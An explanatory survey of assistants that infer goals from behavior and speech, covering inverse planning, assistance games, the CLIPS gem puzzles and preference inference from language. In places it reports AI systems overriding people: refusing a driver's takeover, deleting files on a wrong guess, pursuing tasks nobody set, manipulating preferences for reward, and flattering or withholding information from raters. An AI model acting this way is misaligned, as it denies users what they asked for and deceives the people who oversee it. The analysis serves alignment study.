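# Treating human behavior as evidence rather than instruction in assistant design

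## Behavior as evidence and behavior as instruction

An AI assistant is a program or machine that acts on a person's behalf, such as a chatbot, a household robot, or a self-driving car. Designers can build it to respond to what the person says and does in two ways. An *instruction-following assistant* only carries out explicit requests. An *inferring assistant* treats requests and any other behavior it observes as evidence about what the person wants, and acts on its estimate. The idea of an inferring assistant goes back at least to a typing corrector of around 1970, and researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, have since formalized it mathematically.

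### One request, two assistants

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built puzzles in which a player and a robot work through a grid of locked doors to reach a colored gem. Keys open doors of their own color. In one puzzle, the player asks the robot for a red key, and there are three on the board. With no good way to choose, one literal assistant in the study picked a red key at random, and another satisfied the request with the least effort. An inferring assistant also uses the player's movements to infer that she is after the yellow gem, and fetches the key that gets her there. In a different puzzle, the player asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem. The literal assistants bring only one, while the inferring assistant brings both.

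A robot that takes requests literally may bring the player exactly the key she asked for, even if it opens nothing she needs. A robot that infers what she wants can also get it wrong. If she meant to fetch the second key herself, or had changed her mind about the gem, a robot that brings both keys has done something she never asked for and does not want. In a puzzle, this wastes a few moves. It is much more harmful when an assistant charges an extra item to her credit card, or deletes a file because she probably no longer needs it.

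The two designs differ in how much weight they give a request. Once an instruction-following assistant understands a command, it carries it out regardless of what else it knows. An assistant that treats the request as evidence considers it alongside other evidence, which may outweigh it. Suppose the player walks steadily toward a blue door and then asks for the red key. The instruction-following assistant passes her the red key. The inferring assistant weighs her request against the evidence from her path that she needs the blue key, and chooses whichever key has the stronger support.

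Both spoken orders and physical actions can be treated as either evidence or instruction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that treats every explicit order as evidence about the person's preferences with a "blindly obedient" robot that always does as ordered. In the paper's example of a physical action, a self-driving car should certainly give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. A car that treats the switch as a command hands over control in both cases, while one that treats it as evidence can consider who probably pressed it and why. This allows the car to refuse the child, but it could also refuse the owner by mistake.

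### Evidence of what?

An assistant that treats behavior as evidence could use it to infer several different things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system might aim at: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. For example, a smoker might tell a household assistant to order cigarettes.

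If the assistant aims to follow her *instructions*, it orders cigarettes of some brand and in some quantity. Gabriel worries that such an assistant would take instructions too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. An AI agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled to collect points and never finished the race.

An assistant that aims at a user's *expressed intentions* orders the user's usual brand and does not spend the rent money on it. Gabriel considers this a large improvement and hard to achieve, because the implied meaning of ordinary words depends on a culture and its institutions. But people form intentions based on bad information, and some intend harm. A system that works much faster than its user will also face situations the user has formed no intention about.

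*Revealed preferences* are the preferences a person shows through her choices rather than her stated opinions. An assistant that acted on them might order cigarettes for a smoker before she asks, because she has bought a pack every Friday for years. The data are readily available, and economists have long experience with the method. Gabriel objects that many different sets of goals would explain the same behavior, and that ordinary life reveals little about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. People also choose things that hurt them, out of ignorance or addiction, and they have preferences about how other people should live. Those who have had hard lives may have learned to want less than they deserve, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Four years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported an emerging consensus that revealed preferences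 are not enough, because a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to.

*Informed preferences* are what the smoker would want if she were rational and knew the facts. If she has tried four times to quit, her informed preference may be not to smoke. To infer it, the assistant has to correct the choices it observes, using a rule that doesn't come from those observations. The correction also doesn't remove every harmful wish. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that someone can be fully informed, reason perfectly well and still want to harm herself.

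Her *interests* are whatever is objectively good for her, such as health, security, relationships and autonomy. Her health is a reason against placing the order, but her autonomy is a reason for it, so the assistant has no easy answer even if it aims at her interests. Gabriel thinks this target is incomplete because a person may benefit from stealing without being entitled to steal. He ends with *values*, meaning what the assistant morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it, which raises the question of who gets to choose the principles.

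Of these, only instructions can be given to the assistant directly. It has to infer the rest, and the choice of target changes how much a person's objections count. Suppose the smoker says, "No, that isn't what I wanted." If the assistant aims at her intentions, that remark nearly settles the matter, because she is the best authority on what she meant. If it aims at her health, the remark is weak evidence, because people are often wrong about their health. An assistant that aims at interests can therefore override many objections while working as designed.

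*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that a reward function, the standard way of writing down a goal in this field, can accommodate any of Gabriel's targets with minor changes. The designer therefore chooses among them through the method used to specify the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior, would usually yield revealed preferences. Methods that try to remove the effect of cognitive biases aim for informed preferences.

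### The vocabulary of inference

A handful of terms recur throughout the literature on inferring assistants. The *reward parameters*, written θ, are the unknown quantities that fix how much the person values each outcome. Milli and colleagues write the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* as a weighted sum,

R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a),

where φ lists the features of the action and its result (time saved, say, or money spent) and θ holds the weight that the person gives to each feature. In the basic models the person knows θ and the assistant does not.

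Before it sees a piece of behavior *b*, the assistant assigns a probability to each possible θ. This is its *prior*. Afterwards it has a revised set of probabilities, the *posterior*, which it gets from Bayes' rule:

P(θ | b) ∝ P(b | θ) × P(θ).

The last term is the prior. The term before it is the *human model*, the assistant's assumption about how likely a person with goals θ is to act or speak this way. Without one, behavior is not evidence of anything. A request for a red key is evidence about the player's goals only because people who want red keys ask for them more often than people who do not.

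The most common human model is *noisy rationality*. It assumes that people usually pick the better action but sometimes slip, and that costly slips are rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | θ) ∝ exp(Q(a; θ)/β).

Here Q is the value of the action to someone with goals θ, and β is the noise level. As β approaches zero the person never errs, and as it grows very large the person acts at random. (Some papers, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues among them, multiply by β where Milli and colleagues divide, so that a high β means few mistakes.)

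An example with invented numbers shows the effect of β. Suppose the player wants either the red gem or the blue one, and the right key is worth 3 units to her and the wrong key nothing. From her walking, the assistant puts the probability that she wants blue at 90%. Then she asks for the red key. With β = 1, a player who wants red asks for red about 95% of the time, and a player who wants blue asks for red by mistake about 5% of the time. The posterior for red is then 69%, so the assistant brings the red key. With β = 3, those two rates become 73% and 27%, the posterior for red is only 23%, and the assistant brings the blue key. The switch happens at a β of about 1.4. The two cases differ only in the assistant's assumption about how often she misspeaks, which she may never have seen, let alone agreed to. With β close enough to zero, a single order outweighs any doubt short of certainty, and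 the inferring assistant behaves as if the order were a command.

That calculation covers one moment, but assistance usually runs over many. Researchers model this with a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which describes step-by-step decisions when part of the situation is hidden. In the version that Milli and colleagues use, the hidden part is θ. At each step the person gives an order, and the robot observes the order and the visible state of the world, then chooses an action, which may differ from the one she ordered. The posterior from one step becomes the prior for the next. Planning over many steps also lets the assistant value information, so an action that achieves little now can be worth taking for what it will reveal about θ.

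### Where the idea came from

The typing corrector was called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". Warren Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* dates its introduction to 1970, though Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968. Teitelman wrote it for Lisp programmers, and it grew out of irritation. Years before, he had received an error message saying he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70 of a program. He wondered why the compiler didn't go on and compile if it could identify the word. Later, while working on a teletype with sticking keys that doubled his letters, he realized that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for.

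When Lisp hit a name it could not recognize, DWIM searched a list of names that suited the context and measured how closely each matched what the user had typed. If the only difference was a doubled letter or two swapped letters, it made the correction, printed a notice and carried on. For looser matches it asked the user to approve. If nobody answered, it eventually chose yes or no based on how close the match was. Teitelman remembers that users would start a computation, go for coffee, and come back to find it finished with several corrections made.

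DWIM was more modest than a full inferring assistant, because it normally stepped in only after an error, when the literal reading had already failed. The manual from the research center Xerox PARC therefore told users that a wrong correction did no harm, since they would have had to intervene anyway and could undo the change. It allowed one exception, a mistaken correction that set off something destructive before the user could interrupt, but said this had not yet happened. FOLDOC's *DWIM* entry, taken from a collection of programmers' lore called the Jargon File, describes such a case, though the story is undated and probably improved by retelling. In the story, Teitelman added DWIM to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, where the editor marked backup files with a dollar sign. A colleague typed "delete *$" to clear out his backups. There were none, so DWIM interpreted the command as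 "delete *" and began erasing every file on the disk. He stopped it after half a dozen files.

Guessing at a person's goals, rather than at words as DWIM did, became a research problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng in 2000. The task is to infer what reward function a person is optimizing from measurements of their behavior over time. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues observe in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that this does not yet make an assistant. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but if it adopts their reward function, it will try to get coffee for itself. They instead give the robot one fixed objective, to maximize the person's reward, which it gets better at serving as it learns what that reward is. They develop this into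 a two-player model now known as an assistance game.

Russell turned the approach into a general proposal in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and restates it in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are. His third principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." Russell explains in the essay that if an uncertain machine could never learn more about what people want, it could average over the possibilities once and pursue the result as a fixed goal, like any conventional system. If more evidence may arrive, the machine has a reason to keep watching people and revise its plans.

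In Gabriel's view, people can be mistaken in what they do, so no amount of data about their choices can by itself establish what a machine ought to do. Treating choices as evidence partly answers this objection, because an assistant with a noisy model of human behavior can attribute some bad choices to error rather than preference. But noise of this kind is random and averages out over many observations, while the smoker's Friday purchases do not. An assistant that allows only for random slips therefore cannot distinguish an addict who wishes she could stop from someone who simply enjoys smoking.

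## Inferring goals from what people do

### Working backwards from an action

An assistant can infer a goal from an action if it can predict how people with different goals would act. Suppose a household robot watches a woman walk into her kitchen, where the kettle is on the left and the blender on the right. She wants either tea or a smoothie, and the robot has no idea which, so it gives each goal a prior of 0.5. It then plans her next few minutes under each goal to work out how much turning left or right is worth to her. In invented units, turning left is worth 2 more than turning right if she wants tea, and 2 less if she wants a smoothie.

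When she turns left, the posterior for tea becomes 0.88, because under noisy rationality with β = 1, someone who wants tea turns left 88% of the time and someone who wants a smoothie does so 12% of the time. If she then picks up the kettle and fills it, and each action favors tea by the same margin, the posterior rises to 0.998. Each action multiplies the odds on tea by exp(2/β), about 7.4 when β = 1.

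With β = 4, each action multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, so the posterior is 0.62 after one action and 0.82 after three. A robot that waits until it is 95% sure would switch the kettle on after two actions if it assumed β = 1, and after six if it assumed β = 4. As with the player's request for a red key, the two cases differ only in how error-prone the robot assumes she is.

The formula uses only the ratio of value to noise. A difference of 8 with β = 4 predicts the same choices as a difference of 2 with β = 1, so the robot cannot tell from her choices alone whether she has a strong preference and often makes mistakes, or a weak preference and rarely makes them. Multiplying the odds three times also assumes that her mistakes are unrelated. If she turned left out of habit and then picked up the kettle because it was in front of her, the robot counts one slip as three pieces of evidence.

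Cognitive scientists call this reasoning *inverse planning*. It works backward from a person's actions to their goal, while ordinary planning starts with a goal and finds actions that would achieve it. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used inverse planning in 2009 to explain how people understand each other's actions, and the gem-fetching robot of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues uses it too. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same idea to infer a whole reward function instead of a goal from a short list.

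Early work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people act optimally. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, restate the condition that Ng and Russell derived for a reward function *r* to be consistent with the behavior π of such a person. Simplified to one person acting alone, it is

(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action b.

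Here P_π describes where the person's own behavior leads next, P_b describes where action *b* would lead instead, and γ is a discount on later rewards. (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r is the long-run value of each situation if she carries on as observed. The condition requires that she could not do better by departing from her usual behavior for a single step. A reward function that is zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because every action then earns the same reward.

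Noisy rationality replaces this pass-or-fail test with probabilities. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason for its exponential form. Suppose the assistant knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Many patterns of choice would fit, but the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumption about the person, is the exponential formula. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β.

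### Corrections, choices not made, and the state of a room

People reveal what they want in many ways besides carrying out a task. Jeon and colleagues treat all of them as choices, and give a two-part recipe for interpreting them. The designer lists the options that the person had, and then translates each option into something the robot could do, because the robot can evaluate its own possible movements but not a shove or a button press. The probability that she picks option *c* from the set *C* is then

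P(c | r) = exp(r(ψ(c))/β) / Σ exp(r(ψ(c′))/β),

where ψ is the translation and the sum runs over every option c′ in *C*. (The paper itself multiplies by β.)

Suppose a robot is crossing a room and its owner pushes it off the rug. Her options were all the pushes she could have given. The robot interprets each one as a version of its planned path, bent smoothly through the point where that push would have put it. Her choice is evidence that she wants it to keep off the rug. It isn't evidence about whether she wants the robot to reach its destination, because all the bent paths end there. If she switches the robot off instead, she had two options, which the robot interprets as stopping where it is and carrying on. Praise and criticism are harder to interpret, because experiments have found that people judge a robot against what they expected of it. When she says "bad", she is comparing what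 the robot did with what she thought it would do. The same method covers spoken instructions, which have their own literature.

The set of options a person chose from is usually a guess, and a wrong guess distorts the inference. Jeon and colleagues show how much rejected options can matter. In their simulation, a robot heads for a goal near lava, and a person can either push it onto another path or switch it off. When every push would send the robot through lava, she switches it off. If the robot takes into account that she could have pushed it, it becomes more confident that lava is bad. When a push would work, she pushes, and her choice not to switch the robot off is evidence that she wants it to reach the goal.

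That inference only works if the person weighed one kind of intervention against the other. Jeon and colleagues tested what happens when the robot is wrong about this. They simulated people who chose between pushing the robot and switching it off, either at random or with noise levels of about 0.13, 0.2 or 0.4. The robots assumed noise levels ranging from 0.1 to completely random, and results were averaged over 50 reward functions. For the three groups who chose with some care, a moderately wrong assumption made little difference to what the robot believed. When people chose at random and the robot took the choice to be deliberate, its beliefs were far off and it lost much more reward by acting on them. They conclude that if a person seems bad at choosing between kinds of feedback, the robot should ignore that choice and learn only from the feedback itself. Because the people were simulated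 and the setting was a small grid, the study shows which error is worse but not how often real people would cause it.

An assistant can even learn from people it has never seen act. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Anyone who finds one knows not to knock it down, because it took effort to build and nobody would have made that effort without caring about the result. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The robot considers the different things Alice might care about and simulates how she could have moved around the room before it arrived. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as it is now:

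P(room | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), over all histories that end in this room.

If Alice did not care about vases, she would probably have walked through this one by now. The vase is still intact, which suggests that she does care, so the robot walks around it.

Shah and colleagues compared this algorithm with simpler ways to avoid damage, such as a penalty for changing anything in the room. The penalty also protects the vase, but it fails when Alice wants something changed. In one test, a toy train runs on batteries, one of the two batteries is gone, and the order again mentions only the door. The algorithm infers that Alice used the missing battery to keep the train running, so its robot delivers the other one, while a robot penalized for changes lets the train stop. In another test, the algorithm's robot has no order, but it starts picking apples after seeing two in a basket near some trees.

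The algorithm failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked. The robot broke it, because a vase there would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered histories in which she passed the vase, and it avoided the vase again. If the robot overestimated how long Alice had been in the room, it still learned what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence that she was avoiding it. But it did worse at picking apples, because someone who has collected two apples in 100 steps does not seem to want them much.

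The robot also has to weigh what it infers from the room against Alice's order. Shah and colleagues add the two together after multiplying the order's weights by a hand-tuned number, λ. The robot behaves much like an instruction-following assistant when λ is large, but when λ is small it mostly preserves the room as it found it or continues what Alice seemed to be doing. Shah and colleagues doubt that the apple picking is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

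The robots were also given an exact model of how the world works and the features that might matter. Simulating every possible past is feasible only in small grids. A later paper with the same title as the AIhub article, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extends the method to more complex tasks by using a learned encoding of features.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

All these methods assume a model of how people act on their goals, then use it to infer the goal. An assistant that could learn both from behavior would not need its designer's assumptions about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot determine both. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which includes the person's skills and biases and turns *R* into behavior.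 The assistant observes only the result, *p(R)*. Any reward function is compatible with that result, because some planner would turn it into the observed behavior. More data does not help, because the proof already assumes that the assistant knows what the person would do in every situation.

A smoker who buys a pack every Friday may enjoy smoking and choose sensibly, or she may want to quit and give in every week. She may also want nothing at all and buy cigarettes by reflex, or hate everything she does and reliably pick the worst option available. The last two explanations are absurd, but all four predict the same purchases.

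Scientists usually make such a choice by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of the smoker has to generate her behavior, so a program for her behavior need only be slightly longer than the explanation. A few more lines turn that program into the explanation that she wants nothing and behaves this way anyway. This absurd explanation is therefore always among the simplest. Reversing both her goals and her planner also takes very little code, so the explanation that she wants the exact opposite is about as simple as the right one.

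The last step of their argument is less secure. It requires the sensible explanation to be more complex than the absurd ones, which they argue for but don't prove. A full account of a real person would have to specify how strong each of her biases is. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if this step failed, simplicity could not distinguish a goal from its opposite.

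An assistant therefore needs assumptions that it cannot get from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Noisy rationality is one. It rules out the possibility that a person always picks the worst option, but also the possibility that a smoker wants to quit and fails every week.

Stuart Russell doubted that the result matters much in practice, as Armstrong reports in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*. When the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he might in theory have been trying to lose and played so badly that he won. Russell thought it would be ridiculous to take this possibility seriously.

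Armstrong agrees about Kasparov, but replies that he himself has tried to lose at chess and failed. He was playing his young daughter and wanted to encourage her without making it obvious, but she missed the trick he had left for her. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that he had been trying to win. People can tell the two games apart because they know how prize money or playing against a daughter affects what a chess player wants, which an assistant doesn't automatically know.

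Armstrong then suggests that large language models could supply it, because they have learned from a vast amount of text in which people explain each other's behavior. He described a game to GPT-3, an early large language model, in which Kasparov made a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake. When Armstrong asked whether Kasparov wanted to win, the model answered that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was encouraging to play, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

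This offers a source for the assumptions that the theorem requires rather than refuting it, and Armstrong presents it that way. He cautions that a model that handles the words "human flourishing" well in text may not mean by them what people mean, and that nobody has defined such words for every future situation. One reader objected that text rarely states people's goals accurately, and proposed having the model predict behavior from goals and then working backwards from behavior to goals. Another tried the same prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version that OpenAI had trained with human feedback gave the sensible answers, while the original gave various unhelpful ones. That suggests some of the assumptions came from the people who gave the feedback, or from OpenAI's instructions to them.

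People disagree about what is rational, so it matters who supplies the assumptions used to infer goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A language model that has learned typical judgments may be right about most people but misjudge someone unusual.

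Designers can also choose a limited set of biases and let the assistant work out which ones a person has. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) built an assistant that gives advice and learns people's goals and biases from how they respond. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing inventory, it did better than a version that ignored biases. The theorem still applies because the designers decided which biases were possible.

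### When the assistant influences the behavior it learns from

In the cases so far, the person acts as she would without an assistant, but usually an assistant is already involved and its actions affect hers. Kleine Büning and colleagues study an assistant that can unlock doors in a maze while a person walks to a target only she knows. Her route depends on which doors are open, so what she does in one maze may fit many possible targets. By opening different doors in later rounds, the assistant can learn the target faster than by just watching. When it updates its estimate of the target, it must account for which doors it opened, because if it left only one open, her walking through that door reveals very little.

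People also change their behavior when they can see what an assistant has inferred. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, had people guide a robot arm to an object, and in half the trials the robot displayed the probability it assigned to each object being the goal. With the display, people gave the robot less input, both among 25 participants online (t(24) = 4.271, p < 0.005) and among 10 who used a real arm (t(29) = 2.986, p < 0.005). Someone who lets go of the joystick may just be resting if there is no display, but if there is one, she has probably seen that the robot has identified her goal. The researchers therefore changed the robot's model of the human to assume that people are less willing to exert effort when the robot already assigns their goal a high probability, so continued pushing probably means the robot is wrong. In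 a second study, the robot worked better with both the display and the new model than with either alone.

Some people change their behavior to teach a machine something. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. According to the researchers' university, WashU, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the sums were between $1 and $6. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, and they continued to do so after the researchers told them that their decisions were no longer training it. An assistant that inferred people's preferences directly from these choices would overestimate how much unfairness bothered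 them in ordinary play.

Other people try to control what an algorithm will show them later. Cen (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test for this and also surveyed the participants. Nearly half said they adapt their behavior to recommendation algorithms in everyday life. Some ignore things they like so they won't get too much of the same. An assistant that reads this as dislike infers the opposite of their preference. Teaching or steering can make behavior more informative if the assistant expects it, which is part of the idea behind assistance games.

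A better human model could correct the mistake in all these cases, but it would not stop an assistant from gaining by changing what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they love the product. They show that even an assistant that doubts such a conclusion can have a reason to act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant can either satisfy someone's existing wishes to a value of 10 or give her a new craving that is very easy to satisfy. If the craving counts as what she really wants, the result is worth 1,000. If it does not, her original wishes are satisfied only to a value of 5. If the assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that the craving counts, it expects 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15, from manipulating her, compared with 10 from leaving her alone.

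*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines this problem in settings where preferences change over time. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they happen, three steps total +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead scores higher by converting him. Many recommendation systems maximize clicks or similar reactions in roughly this way.

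A system that plans only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it could not take into account that clickbait gets clicks now and makes users trust its recommendations less later. Judging everything by a person's original preferences does not solve the problem either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he changes his mind.

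The paper also considers judging the result by what people think at the end, and finds that this gives the system even more reason to influence them. It likens this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which people rate answers after reading them. A model trained this way may get higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

The paper compares eight such objectives and finds that each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most careful one lets the assistant act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have, so in Bob's case the assistant does nothing.

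Orders can conflict over time in the same way. In another of the paper's examples, a woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An instruction-following assistant needs a rule about which order counts. An inferring assistant can treat both as evidence, but it still has to decide whether to serve her earlier or later self. If its designers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it could avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer minds what she eats.

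## Inferring goals from what people say

### Words as choices

Someone who says she ate some of the cookies usually means she left a few. The sentence would also be true if she had finished the plate, but then she would probably have said "all". In what linguists call *pragmatic inference*, a listener works out what a speaker means from the context, the words she used, and the words she could have used instead. An assistant can do the same by treating a sentence, like any other action, as evidence of the speaker's goals.

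*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned this idea into a calculation, now called the *rational speech act model*. Suppose a speaker and a listener are looking at a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". She says "blue". *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through this example in three steps.

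The model starts with a *literal listener*, who knows what the words mean and nothing else. This listener rules out the objects that the word does not fit and keeps the rest:

P_literal(object | word) ∝ P(object) × (1 if the word is true of the object, otherwise 0).

"Blue" fits the square and the circle, so each gets a probability of 0.5.

Next comes a *speaker*, who picks her word by predicting what the literal listener would make of it:

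P_speaker(word | object) ∝ exp((log P_literal(object | word) − cost of the word)/β).

This is noisy rationality again. A word is valuable if it leads the literal listener to the right object, and long or awkward words take more effort. (Scontras and colleagues multiply by α where this formula divides by β.) With β = 1 and equal effort for every word, the speaker uses each word in proportion to its chance of success. If she means the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so she says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so she uses them equally often.

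Finally, a *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

P_pragmatic(object | word) ∝ P(object) × P_speaker(word | object).

A speaker who means the square says "blue" with probability 1/2, and one who means the circle says it with probability 1/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4. The square gets 0.1 more than an even split only because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

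How much the listener infers from her not saying "circle" depends on β. At β = 0.5, the listener gives the square a probability of 0.71. As β approaches zero, the listener becomes certain she means the square, because a speaker who never chose badly would have said "circle" if she meant the circle. The prior also matters. If the listener was already 75% sure that she would refer to the circle, hearing "blue" lowers that only to 67%, and the circle remains the better guess.

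Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online. Some played the speaker and bet on which word they would use. Others played the listener and bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group was told that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and their bets on the object served as the prior. The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the average bets of speakers (r = 0.98) and listeners (r = 0.99). Without the easy cases, in which the model predicted 0 or 100%, the correlation for listeners was still 0.87. The prior alone hardly correlated with the listeners' bets (r = 0.19). These are averages over many people, so they don't show how literal or pragmatic any one person is.

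### From a request to a plan

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the robot in their gem puzzles to combine a person's words with her movements. They call the design CLIPS, for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search.

CLIPS models the person as having a goal, planning what she and the robot should each do to reach it, and starting on her own part. Now and then she mentions a few notable steps from the plan, as in "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" As in other inverse planning, the robot works backwards from her behavior to her goal and plan, but it judges each possible goal and plan by how well they explain both her words and her movements.

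A language model estimates how likely a person would be to express a planned step, such as "robot hands over key 1, which is red", in the sentence that the robot heard. It doesn't choose the robot's actions. CLIPS models the speaker more crudely than the rational speech act model does, because it assumes she mentions notable steps at random instead of working out which ones would help the listener most. In exchange, CLIPS can interpret ordinary sentences instead of a list of four words.

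The robot must not treat its own past actions as evidence of the person's goal. This mistake is easy to make because the person's imagined plan includes the robot's actions. Suppose she wants either a gem she can reach alone or one she needs help to reach. With invented numbers, her plan for the solo gem has the robot standing still on 90% of turns, and her plan for the other gem has it standing still on 10%. If the robot has waited two turns because it was unsure what she wanted, and counts that waiting as evidence, it multiplies the odds on the solo gem by 81. It then infers that she needs no help and keeps standing still, which makes it more certain every turn.

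Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by using only the probability of the person's own actions. The robot chose its own actions, so they carry no information about her plan, though her responses to them still count as evidence.

Once the robot has a posterior over her goals, it picks the action with the lowest expected loss, weighting the loss under each goal by that goal's probability. It can therefore help without being sure what she wants. In one puzzle, she asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so the robot opens that one.

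The researchers wrote 30 gem puzzles and 25 problems in a simulated household. In one household problem, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each. The researchers showed the gem puzzles to 100 people, each of whom judged 15, so every puzzle had 50 judgments of what the player wanted and how the robot should help.

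| | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | Probability given to the true goal, household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | not tested |

The player's movements alone were almost useless for inferring her goal in the puzzles, where a blind guess among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, but they became valuable when combined with her words. That probability can't reach 1 in every puzzle because some leave several goals equally possible. CLIPS also correlated closely with the average human judgment, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for ways to help. Assistants that interpreted the request literally needed plans about 1.5 times as long in both settings.

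These conditions favor an assistant that infers goals. The researchers wrote the requests, and a simulated person who actually planned for both parties carried out the rest of the task. The robot, which could not ask questions, had a complete list of possible goals and checked every one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this becomes impossible when there are many goals.

### Preferences that outlast the request

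CLIPS infers what someone wants now, but a person who books flights through an assistant every month may also want it to learn her tastes. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied how much a request such as "I'd like the JetBlue flight" reveals about those tastes.

Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive of the three. An assistant that learned only from her choice of flight might conclude that she likes both JetBlue and high fares. But she called it "the JetBlue flight", not "the expensive flight", which suggests that she cares about the airline but doesn't show how she feels about high fares. She may prefer cheap flights but care more about flying JetBlue.

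Lin and colleagues model the speaker as having two purposes, to get the right flight this time and to describe her preferences for later:

P(words | θ) = α × P_action(words | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(words | θ).

P_action is the probability that she would use these words to point to the best flight for someone with preferences θ. P_reward is the probability that she would use them to describe θ itself. α represents how much she cares about the current booking, and the researchers set it to 0.5.

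The test used pairs of online workers. One got a made-up set of preferences over eight features of a flight and described what she wanted, and the other tried to book it. The model then read her messages and tried to pick the best flight for her from new sets of three. It was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that learned only from the flights she pointed to and 57.8% for one that learned only from her descriptions. Knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the rest would have given an accuracy of 60.2%.

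Adding the choice of flight to the description therefore helped by only 1.3 points on average. The benefit grew as messages accumulated, because people kept mentioning the same few features, while each new choice of flight gave some information about all the features. The test also used the 91 games in which pairs scored highest, so its speakers were better than usual at making themselves understood.

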